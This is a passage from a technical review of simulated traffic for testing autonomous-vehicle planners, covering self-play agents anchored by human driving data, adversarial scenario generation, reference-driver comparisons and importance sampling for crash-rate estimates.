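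The paper's solution, amortised diffusion, revises the old plan instead of discarding it. After generating one complete plan, the method adds noise back to the future, with more noise at later moments. The motion in the next few moments is then almost settled, while the motion eight seconds ahead is almost pure noise. At each step, the network removes some noise from the whole array in one pass, the simulator carries out the first tenth of a second, and the window moves forward, with new noise added on the same rising schedule. This reduces a rollout to 96 passes through the network.

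Amortised diffusion scored 0.673, or 0.703 with a larger network. That is far better than full re-planning, but the larger network scored 0.736 without re-planning. MVTE, the 2023 winner, scored 0.732 on the same version of the metrics while re-planning ten times a second.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *MDG*, came much closer to the token models. They vary the amount of noise by road user and time step during training, and the trained network can turn pure noise into a future in a single pass. MDG scored 0.7844 under the 2025 metrics, almost the same as CAT-K, after only one stage of training. But its agents re-plan only once a second. Huang and colleagues call this fully closed loop, yet B could travel 22 metres before responding to the late merge. They give no score for faster re-planning, so MDG may have the same weakness as the earlier models.

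### Practice among copies

Zhang and colleagues are sceptical of reinforcement learning with hand-written rewards, because it is hard to write a reward for behaving like a human. Researchers who favour self-play agree that this is hard, but think a simulated driver can learn most of what it needs from a very simple reward and a lot of practice.

In self-play, copies of one policy (the network that chooses an agent's actions) drive every road user in the scene. At first they move almost at random and crash constantly. As the policy improves, the other road users around each agent drive better too, so the task gets harder at a suitable pace. Simulators also generate experience quickly, with current ones producing between 300,000 and 20 million steps a second on one consumer graphics card. Because the agents learn from states that their own actions led to, they get plenty of practice at recovering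 from mistakes, which behaviour cloning lacks.

The weakness of self-play is that a simple reward specifies the destination but not how to drive there. Agents can arrive safely in reverse, or on the wrong side of the road, if all the other agents have learned the same habit. According to *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, June 2026), an earlier self-play system, GIGAFLOW, needed nine separately tuned reward terms to produce natural driving. The study replaces this tuning with a small amount of human driving data and measures how much is enough.

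They first trained an "anchor" by behaviour cloning, on amounts of data from 10 minutes to 30 hours. All of it came from the people at the wheel of Waymo's recording vehicles, whose movements are the most accurately recorded in each scene. Thirty minutes corresponds to 200 WOMD scenes. They then froze the anchor and trained a new policy from scratch by self-play. An agent earned +1 for getting within two metres of the place where the recorded road user ended up, and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. The training objective combines this reward with a pull towards the anchor:

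$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PPO}} + 0.075\; \mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\tau(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid o)\right)\right]$$

The first term is the usual objective of PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. In the second, τ is the anchor, π is the new policy and *o* is what an agent observes. The average is over situations the policy itself gets into, so the anchor also influences it in situations that no recording covers. Training ran for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, and took 15 hours on one graphics card.

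The comparison model was SMART, an imitation model, after CAT-K fine-tuning. All models were tested on 10,000 scenes that none of them had trained on. For the last column below, each model drove only the tested vehicle while all other traffic repeated its logged movements, and the column includes only collisions that the tested vehicle caused.

| | Human driving used | Realism score | Collisions among own copies | At-fault collisions among replayed traffic |
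|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | none | 0.680 | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.725 | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| SMART with CAT-K | 52 days | 0.755 | 6.1% | 1.6% |

Most of the driving skill came from practice. The 30-minute anchor alone reached its destination without a collision or leaving the road in 37% of scenes with replayed traffic, while the policy trained through practice with that anchor did so in 97%.

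The human data mostly changed the agents' driving style. Agents without an anchor finished in 38 steps on average, while those with one took 64. The anchor cut the average distance from the recorded driver, measured along the direction of travel, from 13.3 to 5.6 metres. Cornelisse and colleagues also observed that the anchored agents left longer gaps and gave way more at junctions. The collisions they caused were milder, with 2% changing a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph, compared with 23% for self-play alone.

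In a further experiment, the team trained some agents only against replayed traffic, to test whether it matters that the other agents react. These agents did very well in replayed traffic, with at-fault collision rates of 0.2% to 0.3%, but worse among copies of themselves, at 0.8% to 1.2%. Training only against cars that never react seems to prepare agents poorly for reactive traffic.

### How each side reads the results

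Cornelisse and colleagues conclude that similarity to recorded driving does not guarantee safety or competence. SMART had the highest realism score but also by far the most collisions among its own copies. The team thinks that when simulation takes little compute, human data is best used to lightly constrain training rather than as its main source.

A developer who wants traffic that matches human driving could draw the opposite conclusion from the same table. The imitator was still the most realistic, and giving the anchor 30 hours of human driving instead of 30 minutes did not close the gap. Realism stayed at about 0.725, which the team suspects is due to the quality of the anchor. The self-play agents also had an advantage, since each was given the end point of the recorded drive as its goal, while SMART uses only the past and the map.

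The size of the gap in collisions is also uncertain. The study reports that SMART left the road in 53.5% of cases when driving among copies of itself, but in only 1.1% among replayed traffic. This is hard to reconcile with WOSAC, where SMART with CAT-K has a likelihood of 0.95 for staying on the road. The way the study ran or measured the model may have put SMART at a disadvantage. SMART's realism score of 0.755 is also below its 0.7846 on the leaderboard, so the scores in the table are comparable only with one another.

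The last column also needs care because it measures how well each model drives the tested vehicle, not how well it serves as traffic. Collisions among copies are more relevant to a model's use as traffic, but they do not show how the agents would respond to a planner that drives unlike them. Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge that replayed and IDM cars are only stand-ins for people. On the 200 hardest interactive scenes, the at-fault rate of their anchored agents rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%, although in some of those collisions a replayed car cut in so sharply that the agent could hardly have avoided it.

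The two methods have moved closer together. SMART-R1 and the anchored agents both learn from a reward plus a penalty for departing from a model of human driving. SMART-R1 has already been trained to imitate and is rewarded for resembling the recording, while the anchored agents start untrained and are rewarded for arriving safely. The better choice of traffic depends on what a developer is measuring. An imitator's own crashes distort a count of collisions. In a test of whether a planner leaves enough room when it merges, agents that drive at the wrong speed or keep the wrong distance can be just as misleading, even if they never crash.

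## The view that simulated traffic should seek out failures

Developers also use simulation to find a planner's faults, and realistic traffic is a slow way to do that. Suppose a planner crashes once in 10,000 hours of ordinary driving. In a perfectly realistic simulator, a developer would have to run about 4.5 million eight-second rollouts, nearly all of them uneventful, to see one crash on average. An engineer usually needs several crashes to tell which share a cause, and has to reproduce them after changing the software to check that the change worked.

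In adversarial testing, one or more simulated agents, called adversaries, drive in ways that make the tested vehicle likely to fail. In the late merge, a realistic B fails to react in two of every 100 runs, while an adversarial B can fail to react in every run. The tester can also vary how late B brakes to find out what the planner can handle.

The failures can also be used to train planners. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) inserted a vehicle on a collision course into recorded scenes and calculated how the tested vehicle could brake or swerve to avoid it. They trained two camera-based planners on 100 of these scenarios, mixed with 100 ordinary scenes. On a separate closed-loop benchmark, the collision rate of one planner, SparseDrive, fell from 52.7% to 28.2%. The other, UniAD, improved only modestly, despite large gains in open-loop tests. SparseDrive chooses from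 a fixed list of trajectories, and the team had added nine evasive ones to the original 18, which may explain part of the difference.

### Three ways to make a simulated driver dangerous

One method adjusts the trajectory of an agent, B, until the planner fails. It starts with B's recorded acceleration and steering, runs the scene with the planner, and measures the danger, for example as the smallest gap between B and the planner's vehicle. It calculates how a small change in each of B's actions would affect that gap, makes the changes that shrink it, and runs the scene again. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that some systems calculate these changes through a simple model of how a car moves. Others, such as STRIVE, search within a learned traffic model's internal representation of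 the scene, which keeps the motion closer to real driving.

Another method steers a diffusion model while it generates a future. The tester supplies an "energy", a formula whose value is low when the situation is dangerous, and the simulator repeatedly adjusts the unfinished future to lower its energy. These adjustments make the motion more hazardous, while the denoising steps make it more like recorded driving. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (Pal, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses different energies for different manoeuvres. Its energy for a cut-in is the average squared distance between the adversary and the centre line of the tested vehicle's lane, so lowering it moves the adversary into that lane.

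Token models allow a simpler approach. *SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the 20 most likely of 3,969 movements and normally chooses the one that brings the adversary closest to the tested vehicle, instead of drawing each movement at random from the model's probabilities. In the late merge, B might then hold its speed or accelerate a little if those movements are among the 20, but it would not swerve across two lanes at full throttle.

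### Hazard within a limit

All three methods look for hazardous scenes that are still reasonably like real traffic. Let *p*₀(*s*) be the probability of scene *s* under the base traffic model, *q*(*s*) its probability under the adversarial one, and *H*(*s*) a score for how hazardous it is. The problem is then

$$\max_q \; \sum_s q(s)\,H(s) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_0) = \sum_s q(s)\ln\frac{q(s)}{p_0(s)} \;\le\; \delta$$

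The bound δ limits how far the adversarial traffic may depart from the base model. At the best *q*, moving a little probability from one scene to another cannot add hazard without breaking the bound. This gives

$$q^*(s) = \frac{p_0(s)\,e^{\beta H(s)}}{Z}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities sum to 1, and β rises from zero as the bound loosens. Pal and colleagues write guided sampling in the same form, with the energy in place of −*H*.

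In the late merge, let *H* be 1 if B hits the tested vehicle and 0 otherwise. The base model produces a collision in 2% of runs.

| Bound δ | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 0.08 | 10% |
| 1.27 | 50% |
| 3.91 | 100% |

At δ = 3.91, the natural logarithm of 50, every run contains a collision. The same inattentive drivers who make up 2% of ordinary traffic cause these collisions, but they appear far more often. Loosening the bound further changes nothing as long as *H* only counts collisions. Rarer failures require a looser bound. For a crash that happens once in a million runs, the same calculation gives 13.8.

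Most hazard scores also reward closeness or a high impact speed, so loosening the bound keeps changing the traffic. B first brakes late, then not at all, and eventually accelerates into the tested vehicle. Without a bound, all the probability goes to the most hazardous scene to which the base model assigns any probability, however small. At any setting above zero, the share of runs with a crash cannot be used to estimate the crash rate on the road unless the tester corrects each run with an importance weight.

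Cui and colleagues tested the effect of loosening the limit by varying how many of the most likely movements the adversary could choose from in recorded scenes from WOMD. The last column shows how far the distribution of the adversary's speeds differed from the recorded one, with 0 meaning they were identical.

| Movements allowed | Collisions with a replayed vehicle | Scenes a reacting planner solved | Departure from recorded speeds |
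|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.3% | 90.1% | 0.153 |
| 20 | 76.1% | 86.5% | 0.161 |
| 50 | 79.4% | 81.7% | 0.495 |
| 100 | 80.5% | 80.1% | 0.517 |

Increasing the number of movements from 10 to 20 nearly quadruples the collision rate with almost no loss of realism. A further increase to 50 adds only three percentage points to the collision rate but triples the departure from recorded speeds.

A limit on rank is a rough substitute for δ. When the model assigns nearly all the probability to one movement, even the fifth most likely movement may be very improbable. The limit also applies to each movement separately. Human drivers occasionally do something unusual, but they seldom choose the most threatening of 20 options every half-second.

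### Collisions with replayed and reacting vehicles

SaFeR's headline collision rate of 76.1% measures how often the adversary hit a tested vehicle that could not react. Cui and colleagues took 1,000 interactive WOMD scenes and used the road user marked as interacting with the tested vehicle as the adversary. The tested vehicle repeated its recorded drive whatever the adversary did.

In a separate run, the planner DiffusionPlanner drove the tested vehicle and solved 86.5% of the scenes, so an engineer could find a fault in this planner in at most 13.5%. An older method, ADV-BMT, produced collisions with the replayed vehicle in 91.5% of scenes, but DiffusionPlanner solved only 32.4% of them. On 1,000 nuPlan scenes, SaFeR produced collisions in 75.7%, and 80.1% were solved.

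In *CCFM*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) counted collisions with planners that did react. Their traffic model uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which a network learns to turn random noise into realistic sequences of actions. At each moment of the simulation, a selector scores nearby vehicles and four types of collision (rear-end, side, cut-in and head-on) on the proximity, geometric suitability and legality of the manoeuvre. It then picks one vehicle as the adversary and one type of collision.

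The model then generates the adversary's actions in small steps. After each step, CCFM moves the unfinished sequence to the nearest one that would cause a collision with the chosen point of contact, angle and severity. It then mixes some of the original noise back in, so that the early steps stay close to what the network has learned. CCFM reverses the bounded problem above by requiring a collision and trying to keep the departure from normal driving small.

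The calculation uses the tested vehicle's currently planned trajectory, which is a form of intent leakage. But the planner can change its plan when the adversary moves, so many intended collisions never happen. In eight-second runs, CCFM's adversary hit the tested vehicle in 46.4% of scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and in 83.1% of nuPlan scenes. The rates for SAFE-SIM, an earlier diffusion method, were 25.8% and 42.1%. In twenty-second runs, CCFM's rates were 59.9% and 95.2%.

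Requiring a collision raised the collision rate much more than encouraging one. On nuScenes, the traffic model produced collisions in 8.2% of scenes without adversarial steering, 10.2% with a term encouraging collisions, and 46.4% with the full method. The loss of realism depends on the measure. The full method hardly changed the distribution of accelerations compared with the unsteered model, but the share of surrounding vehicles that left the road rose from 2.3% to 5.4%.

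The figures of 76.1% and 46.4% do not show that SaFeR is better than CCFM at finding failures. The closest counterpart to CCFM's figure is the 13.5% of scenes that DiffusionPlanner did not solve in SaFeR, and even those two numbers come from different scenes and planners. Unlike CCFM, SaFeR also tries to exclude crashes that no driver could avoid.

Pal and colleagues also tested planners that could react, using adversaries that cut in and braked in 25 hand-picked nuPlan scenes. Without an adversary, their own planner scored 84.65 and an existing planner scored 80.49. With an adversary, their planner's score fell to 53.96, while the existing planner's fell only to 67.29. This supports the argument that tests in ordinary traffic can miss a planner's weaknesses, although 25 scenes are too few to establish which planner is more robust. Both planners only slowed down when the adversary cut in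 or braked and never tried to steer around it, a specific fault that engineers can work on.

### Several adversaries at once

Some failures require more than one difficult road user. In the late merge, the planner might cope with B closing the gap from behind, or with the lorry ahead braking, but not with both together. Testing every possible group of adversaries takes too long in dense traffic, and a failure does not show which members of the group caused it.

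Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *World Models as Adversaries*, treat the problem as a game between a planner and the traffic:

$$\max_{\text{planner}}\;\min_{\text{traffic},\,A}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\,U(\text{planner},\,\text{traffic},\,A)\,\right] \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad |A| \le K$$

*U* rewards progress and penalises crashes and other violations. *A* is the set of adversaries, and *K* is its maximum size, which was two in the tests. A further constraint keeps the planner's behaviour in ordinary traffic close to what it was before.

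One token model generates all the traffic, and each road user has a role, either background or attacker. Because both roles use the same network, changing a road user's role changes how likely each movement is, but the set of possible movements stays the same. To choose the attackers, the method first runs the scene with everyone in the background role and scores each road user by how much of a threat it could pose and how realistic its attack would be. It then picks a main attacker and the most promising partner.

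During training, the method works out each attacker's contribution by switching it back to the background role:

$$\Delta_i = U(A \setminus \{i\}) - U(A)$$

Suppose the planner scores 0.90 when neither B nor the lorry attacks, 0.80 when only B does, 0.85 when only the lorry does, and 0.40 when both do. B's contribution is the drop in score when it joins the lorry's attack, 0.85 − 0.40 = 0.45. The lorry's is the drop when it joins B's, 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. Together they lower the score by 0.50. Each attacker's reward combines its own contribution with the team's. If the lorry's braking made no difference, its own contribution would be zero, but a purely shared reward would still credit it as much as B.

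A small classifier then predicts whether the second attacker will make the attack more effective, and the method includes it only if that is likely enough. Forcing two attackers into every scene made the traffic more stressful but less realistic.

Nie and colleagues tested the trained adversaries on seven reacting planners in difficult nuPlan scenes. The planners' average score fell from 70.24 with ordinary learned traffic to 67.46 with the adversaries. Every planner scored lower, by 1.25 to 4.15 points, and Plan-R1, the planner on which the adversaries had trained, lost the most. But the adversaries mostly obstructed the planners rather than making them crash. The average score for progress fell by 4.6 points, while the average score for avoiding collisions fell by only 0.4, and two planners collided slightly less.

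Training Plan-R1 against the adversaries helped more than that small drop might suggest, raising its score from 77.45 to 80.05 on difficult scenes with replayed traffic and from 34.89 to 40.70 on a benchmark of rare interactions. Without the constraint on ordinary driving, the planner did about as well on the difficult scenes, but its score in randomly chosen scenes with reacting traffic fell from 90.71 to 88.60. Repairing only the failures that an adversary finds can therefore make the planner worse at everyday driving.

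### Crashes that no driver could avoid

The main objection to adversarial testing is that engineers can learn nothing about the planner from some crashes. Suppose the tested vehicle is travelling at 80 km/h when an adversary pulls out from the kerb 20 metres ahead and stops. Even if the tested vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² immediately, it needs 31 metres to stop. Unless it has room to swerve, it will crash whichever planner it uses, so engineers can't use the test to compare planners.

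Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones. Their results suggest that both kinds occurred. A planner with explicit collision avoidance crashed in 36.1% of scenes, compared with 51.6% for an IDM planner, so better driving prevented some of the crashes. But about half of CCFM's collisions were at the rear of the tested vehicle, where a planner often has the fewest options. The planner can still be partly at fault in a rear impact. In the late merge, B hits the tested vehicle from behind after the planner chose the ten-metre gap.

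Pal and colleagues found that an adversary aiming at the tested vehicle's current position often caused abrupt or unavoidable collisions. Their collision term therefore directs the adversary toward where the vehicle will be a little later, which gives the planner more time to respond.

SaFeR applies an explicit feasibility constraint. For each possible movement of the adversary, it asks whether the tested vehicle could still escape if it drove as well as possible from then on. Let *h* be −1 while the vehicles are more than 0.3 metres apart and +16 when they are closer. The feasibility value of a state *s* is

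$$V(s) = \min_{\pi}\;\max_{t}\; h(s_t)$$

The maximum gives the worst moment of a future, and the minimum gives the way of driving, π, that makes this worst moment least bad. If *V* is zero or less, at least one escape exists. Cui and colleagues call the set of all states where this is true the Largest Feasible Region. If any allowed movements keep the tested vehicle inside that region, the adversary picks the one that brings it closest. If none do, it picks the movement that comes nearest to making an escape possible again.

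Calculating *V* exactly would mean trying every way of driving, so the team trained a neural network to estimate it from 300,000 simulated interactions. Removing the constraint raised the collision rate with the replayed vehicle from 76.1% to 82.7%, but it also reduced the share of scenes that DiffusionPlanner solved from 86.5% to 52.7%. The constraint evidently removes many unsolvable scenes. The size of the gain may depend on the planner, because DiffusionPlanner also drove the tested vehicle in a third of the network's training interactions.

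An escape that exists in theory may be impossible for any real driver, for example if the tested vehicle would have to brake before the adversary did anything unusual. To rule this out, Zeng and colleagues first generate the attack against a tested vehicle that does not react. They then hold the attack fixed and look for a response that begins only after the attack has become observable. A program accepts the scenario if both the attack and the response meet a formal specification.

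The order matters because optimising both vehicles together can spoil the scenario. The attacker can move away to satisfy the tested vehicle's safety goal, or chase the vehicle as it escapes. Zeng and colleagues found that their method's rate of valid scenarios was 14 percentage points higher than a conventional weighted objective's, even after they tuned that objective for each type of scenario. Their method produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 types of pre-crash situation that their data could represent.

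### Comparison with a competent human

A tester may also want to know whether a good human driver would have avoided the crash. To find out, the tester puts a reference driver, which is a model of such a person, in the tested vehicle's place. If the reference driver avoids a crash that the planner did not, the planner has a fault worth investigating. If both crash, the scene is weaker evidence against the planner.

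Waymo (2022) compared its system with NIEON in urgent situations. NIEON is a model of an unimpaired human whose eyes are always on the conflict, and it mainly models when that person would react. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced ReD (Reference Driver), which it developed with Delft University of Technology. ReD also models how the person's beliefs change as the situation develops and whether they brake, swerve or do both. ReD needs no human annotation, so Waymo expects it could run on thousands of scenarios.

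*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying model. The simulated driver estimates the other vehicle's position and speed from how large the vehicle looks and how fast that size is growing, and it cannot detect growth below a threshold. It then imagines several futures for the other vehicle, at first mostly ones in which that vehicle obeys the rules of the road. If the other vehicle breaks a rule, the driver starts to consider further violations.

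At each step, the model calculates how badly the driver's current plan fits these expectations, a quantity the team calls surprise. Surprise accumulates, and when it reaches a threshold, the driver makes a new plan. Like a human, the driver can consider only a limited number of options and needs 0.2 seconds to move a foot between the pedals. It chooses the option that best balances safety, progress, lane-keeping and smooth driving. In one simulation, a driver following a car at 15 m/s with a gap of 1.5 seconds took 0.6 seconds to perceive that the car ahead was braking.

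Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to match how people respond when a car ahead brakes suddenly and when an oncoming car crosses into their lane. With the same settings, it also closely reproduced how people responded when a car failed to give way at a junction. This is encouraging, but an adversarial simulator can generate far more situations than these three.

Such a model is hard to use as a judge because it assumes that the other vehicle does not react to the driver. Many adversaries do react, so the planner and the reference driver could face different attacks even if the scene starts the same way. A tester can avoid this by recording the adversary's movements against the planner and replaying them for the reference driver, but the replayed adversary may miss a driver who takes a different path.

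The result also depends on when the reference driver takes over. In the late merge, if it takes over once the tested vehicle is already in the ten-metre gap, it may crash too, and the comparison won't count merging there as the planner's fault. If it takes over on the slip road, it may wait for a larger gap. Waymo says ReD can model both this kind of anticipation and last-second reactions.

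## The view that simulation should estimate a crash rate

Before driverless cars go into service, someone has to judge whether they will crash too often. A realism score is not enough for this, because it describes the traffic rather than the planner. A list of failures is not enough either. Suppose adversarial testing finds ten faults in one planner, each causing one crash per 100 million kilometres, and a single fault in another planner that causes one crash per million kilometres. The second planner crashes ten times as often, even though its list of faults is shorter.

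Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, similarly argued that tests that look only for the worst situation ignore how often it occurs, so they reveal little about real risk and may compare designs unfairly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, apply the argument to deployment. They consider neural-network planners too unpredictable for a fixed set of test scenarios, and want an unbiased estimate of the overall crash rate to show whether self-driving cars benefit society. They also cite a finding that over 90% of self-driving crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A search for extreme situations could therefore miss much of the risk.

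Road driving eventually yields a crash rate too. But *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) points out that the usual statistics assume a constant rate, and a software update can change it. A developer can repeat a simulation after each update.

### What plain sampling costs

The simplest method is to run the planner *N* times in realistic traffic and count the crashes. If each rollout crashes with probability *p*, the share that crash has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). Dividing by *p* gives the relative standard error:

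$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}$$

*Np* is the expected number of crashes in *N* rollouts, so estimating the crash rate with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 crashes, however rare they are. If *p*, the probability of a crash in one rollout, is one in a million, 100 crashes take about 100 million rollouts. At eight seconds each, those rollouts add up to about 25 years of simulated driving.

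A planner with that crash probability would not be a good driver. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) puts the American average at about 1.9 crashes per million miles. An eight-second rollout at 50 km/h covers 111 metres, so a planner that matched the average driver would crash about once in 7.6 million rollouts. Estimating its crash rate by plain sampling would then take 760 million rollouts.

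### Making crashes common and correcting for it

Importance sampling can cut this cost enormously. The tester draws rollouts from an altered traffic model in which crashes are common, then counts each crash as only a fraction of one. As before, *p*₀(*s*) and *q*(*s*) are the probabilities of a rollout *s* under the ordinary and the altered traffic model, and *f*(*s*) is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by *q*(*s*) leaves the crash probability unchanged:

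$$p = \sum_s p_0(s)\,f(s) = \sum_s q(s)\,\frac{p_0(s)}{q(s)}\,f(s)$$

The ratio *w*(*s*) = *p*₀(*s*)/*q*(*s*) is the importance weight. The sum on the right is an average over rollouts from the altered model, so the tester can estimate it from *N* of those:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(s_i)\,f(s_i)$$

In the late merge, B fails to react in 2% of ordinary runs. If the altered model raises this to 50%, each run in which B fails gets a weight of 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04. These runs are half the total, so their weighted share is 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02, the original 2%.

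Suppose a crash has a probability of one in a million, the altered traffic produces it in 1% of rollouts, and every crash has a weight of 1/10,000. The estimate is the share of rollouts that crash divided by 10,000, so it has the same relative error as that share. The tester still needs about 100 crashes for a 10% error, but can now get them from 10,000 rollouts instead of 100 million.

In theory, one rollout would be enough to find *p* if the altered model produced only crashes, in their natural proportions, because every rollout would then have a weight of exactly *p*. But O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues note in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) that nobody can build that model without already knowing *p*. Testers instead try to approximate that model. They have to give every possible crash some chance of occurring, because the estimate leaves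 out any crash that the altered model never produces, however many rollouts they run.

### Why the planner can remain a black box

To calculate a weight, the tester seems to need the probability of everything in the rollout, including the planner's own choices. A company may keep its planner secret, and the planner may not produce probabilities at all. In a factorised rollout, this doesn't matter. At each step *t*, the planner takes an action *a*ₜ and the traffic makes its moves *u*ₜ, and both depend only on the shared history *h*ₜ. Writing π for the planner gives

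$$w = \frac{\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\; p_0(u_t \mid h_t)}{\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\; q(u_t \mid h_t)} = \prod_t \frac{p_0(u_t \mid h_t)}{q(u_t \mid h_t)}$$

The same planner drives in both models, so its probabilities cancel in the weight. The probability of the starting scene also cancels unless the tester changes it, which adds another ratio. An outside assessor can therefore run the planner as a black box and calculate the weight from the traffic's moves alone. Liu and colleagues designed their test for independent assessors on this principle.

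The method restricts the choice of traffic model because the tester has to know how probable each of the traffic's moves was. A model that draws everyone's whole future at once doesn't give separate probabilities for those moves. Token models such as SMART already calculate the probability of each move, whereas diffusion models usually generate motion without giving its probability.

### When a few weights decide the result

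If the tester alters the behaviour of 30 vehicles throughout an 80-step rollout, the weight is a product of 2,400 ratios. Even when most of these are close to 1, the product can be very small or very large. Suppose a driver has a 1% chance of doing something unusual at each step, and the altered model raises this to 2%. The ratio is 0.5 at steps where the driver does it and about 1.01 at the others.

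Statisticians often measure the damage by the effective sample size, which is the number of rollouts divided by the average squared weight. For this example, it works out as follows:

| What the tester alters | Ratios in the product | What 10,000 rollouts are worth |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle for one second | 10 | about 9,500 |
| One vehicle for the whole rollout | 80 | about 6,700 |
| Thirty vehicles for the whole rollout | 2,400 | less than one |

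In the last case, a few rollouts with huge weights determine the estimate and the rest hardly count. This is called weight degeneracy.

A tester may not notice that the estimate is wrong. Suppose a planner's true crash probability is one in a million, with 0.2 per million coming from cars cutting in and 0.8 per million from pedestrians. The altered traffic produces cut-in crashes in 1% of rollouts but leaves pedestrian behavior unchanged. After 10,000 rollouts, the tester has about 100 cut-in crashes, each with a weight of 1/50,000. The estimate is 0.2 per million, a fifth of the true value, with an apparent error of only 10%.

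The chance that at least one pedestrian crash has occurred by then is 0.8%. If one has, its weight is about 1, and the estimate jumps to roughly 100 per million. The estimate is unbiased because its average over endless repetitions is exactly one per million, but a tester who does this once will almost certainly report a fifth of the true rate.

Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) show in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that general-purpose methods can underestimate a probability in this way without any standard check revealing it. They propose calculating an upper bound instead. A neural network learns a region that contains all the dangerous scenes and some harmless ones, and importance sampling estimates the probability of the whole region. The result may be too high but should not be too low. The guarantee requires, roughly, that making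 a dangerous scene more extreme in any respect never makes it safe. This is plausible for a car closing a gap, but less so for a busy junction.

### From one cut-in to whole journeys

Early work kept the weights stable by describing traffic with only a few variables. Zhao and colleagues described a car cutting in by its speed, the gap it left and the time to collision, and fitted this model to recorded lane changes in Michigan. They estimated crash, injury and conflict rates 2,000 to 20,000 times faster than they could have through ordinary driving.

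O'Kelly and colleagues attempted a much larger simulation, of a two-kilometre stretch of motorway in California with five other vehicles. It could test a complete driving system, including one that drove from camera images. Their importance sampler altered the other vehicles' starting positions, angles and speeds, along with 404 parameters of the neural network that drove them. Drawing these values once per rollout avoided a product over time steps in the importance weights, but there were still about 500 values. To keep the weights stable and the driving human-like, the team let the average of each network parameter shift by no more than 0.01.

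The team used the cross-entropy method to find the altered distribution. The simulator runs a batch of rollouts, shifts the distribution towards the most dangerous 1% and repeats. They counted a rollout as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold. The table gives their estimates per million rollouts, with standard errors, for a planner that used laser-scanner data.

| Threshold (s) | Plain, 1.3 million rollouts | Plain, 100,000 | Importance sampling, 100,000 |
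|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 20 ± 14.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 |
| 0.15 | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 100 ± 31.6 | 66.1 ± 15 |
| 0.20 | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 |

At the rarest level, plain sampling would have needed about 250,000 rollouts to match the standard error that importance sampling reached with 100,000. At the most common level, importance sampling gave no gain. The search for the altered distribution took another 500,000 rollouts, though 20,000 were enough for the camera-based planner. The method produced dangerous events 2 to 20 times as often as plain sampling. This is far below the figures of Zhao and colleagues, probably because O'Kelly and colleagues altered many more quantities and their events were less rare.

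Later researchers kept the detailed traffic and altered it only at moments when a driver's action could cause a crash. Yang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates*, calculate that even a ten-second overtaking scene with three vehicles has more than 1,000 dimensions. At most time steps in such a scene, nothing another driver does could cause a crash. If the tester leaves those steps unchanged, *p*₀ and *q* are equal there, so their ratio is 1.

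At each step, Liu and colleagues choose one vehicle to alter. For each move a vehicle could make, they multiply the probability that a driver makes it by the chance that it leads to a crash with the tested vehicle, then add up the results. The vehicle with the highest total becomes more likely to make its dangerous moves, and all others drive normally. Because the planner's workings are unknown, the method estimates the chance of a crash using a model of a human driver instead. If the planner fails in a situation that a human would handle easily, the method is unlikely to make that situation more common, and the tester may miss it, as with the pedestrians above.

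Yang and colleagues reduce the error further by using control variates, which are quantities whose true average is known. If a control variate should average 1 but averages 1.2 in the sample, the sample happens to contain too many rollouts of some kind, and a regression adjusts the crash estimate to correct for this. This sped up their evaluation by a further factor of about 30.

### Learning when to be dangerous

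Feng and colleagues trained a neural network to decide how likely a selected vehicle should be to make a dangerous manoeuvre. They based the reward on the variance of the crash estimate, so the network learned to make the estimate precise rather than to cause crashes. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed on a related task of causing crashes because almost none of the training data was relevant to them. The team therefore kept only the steps at which a crash was realistically possible and joined them together. On a two-lane motorway, this left 0.22% of the steps.

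Each test covered 400 metres of that road. The planner crashed in 0.32% of tests with the trained traffic, against 0.0000158% with ordinary simulated traffic. Getting a 90% confidence interval of about ±30% took 190 million tests with ordinary traffic and about 91,000 with trained traffic. The average crash had a weight of about 1/20,000. If every crash had had that weight, about 9,300 tests would have been enough, so the uneven weights raised the number of tests about tenfold. On 25-kilometre trips, the method needed 1,800 tests instead of 1.7 million. Evidently, the weights can remain usable over long rollouts if only a few moments are altered.

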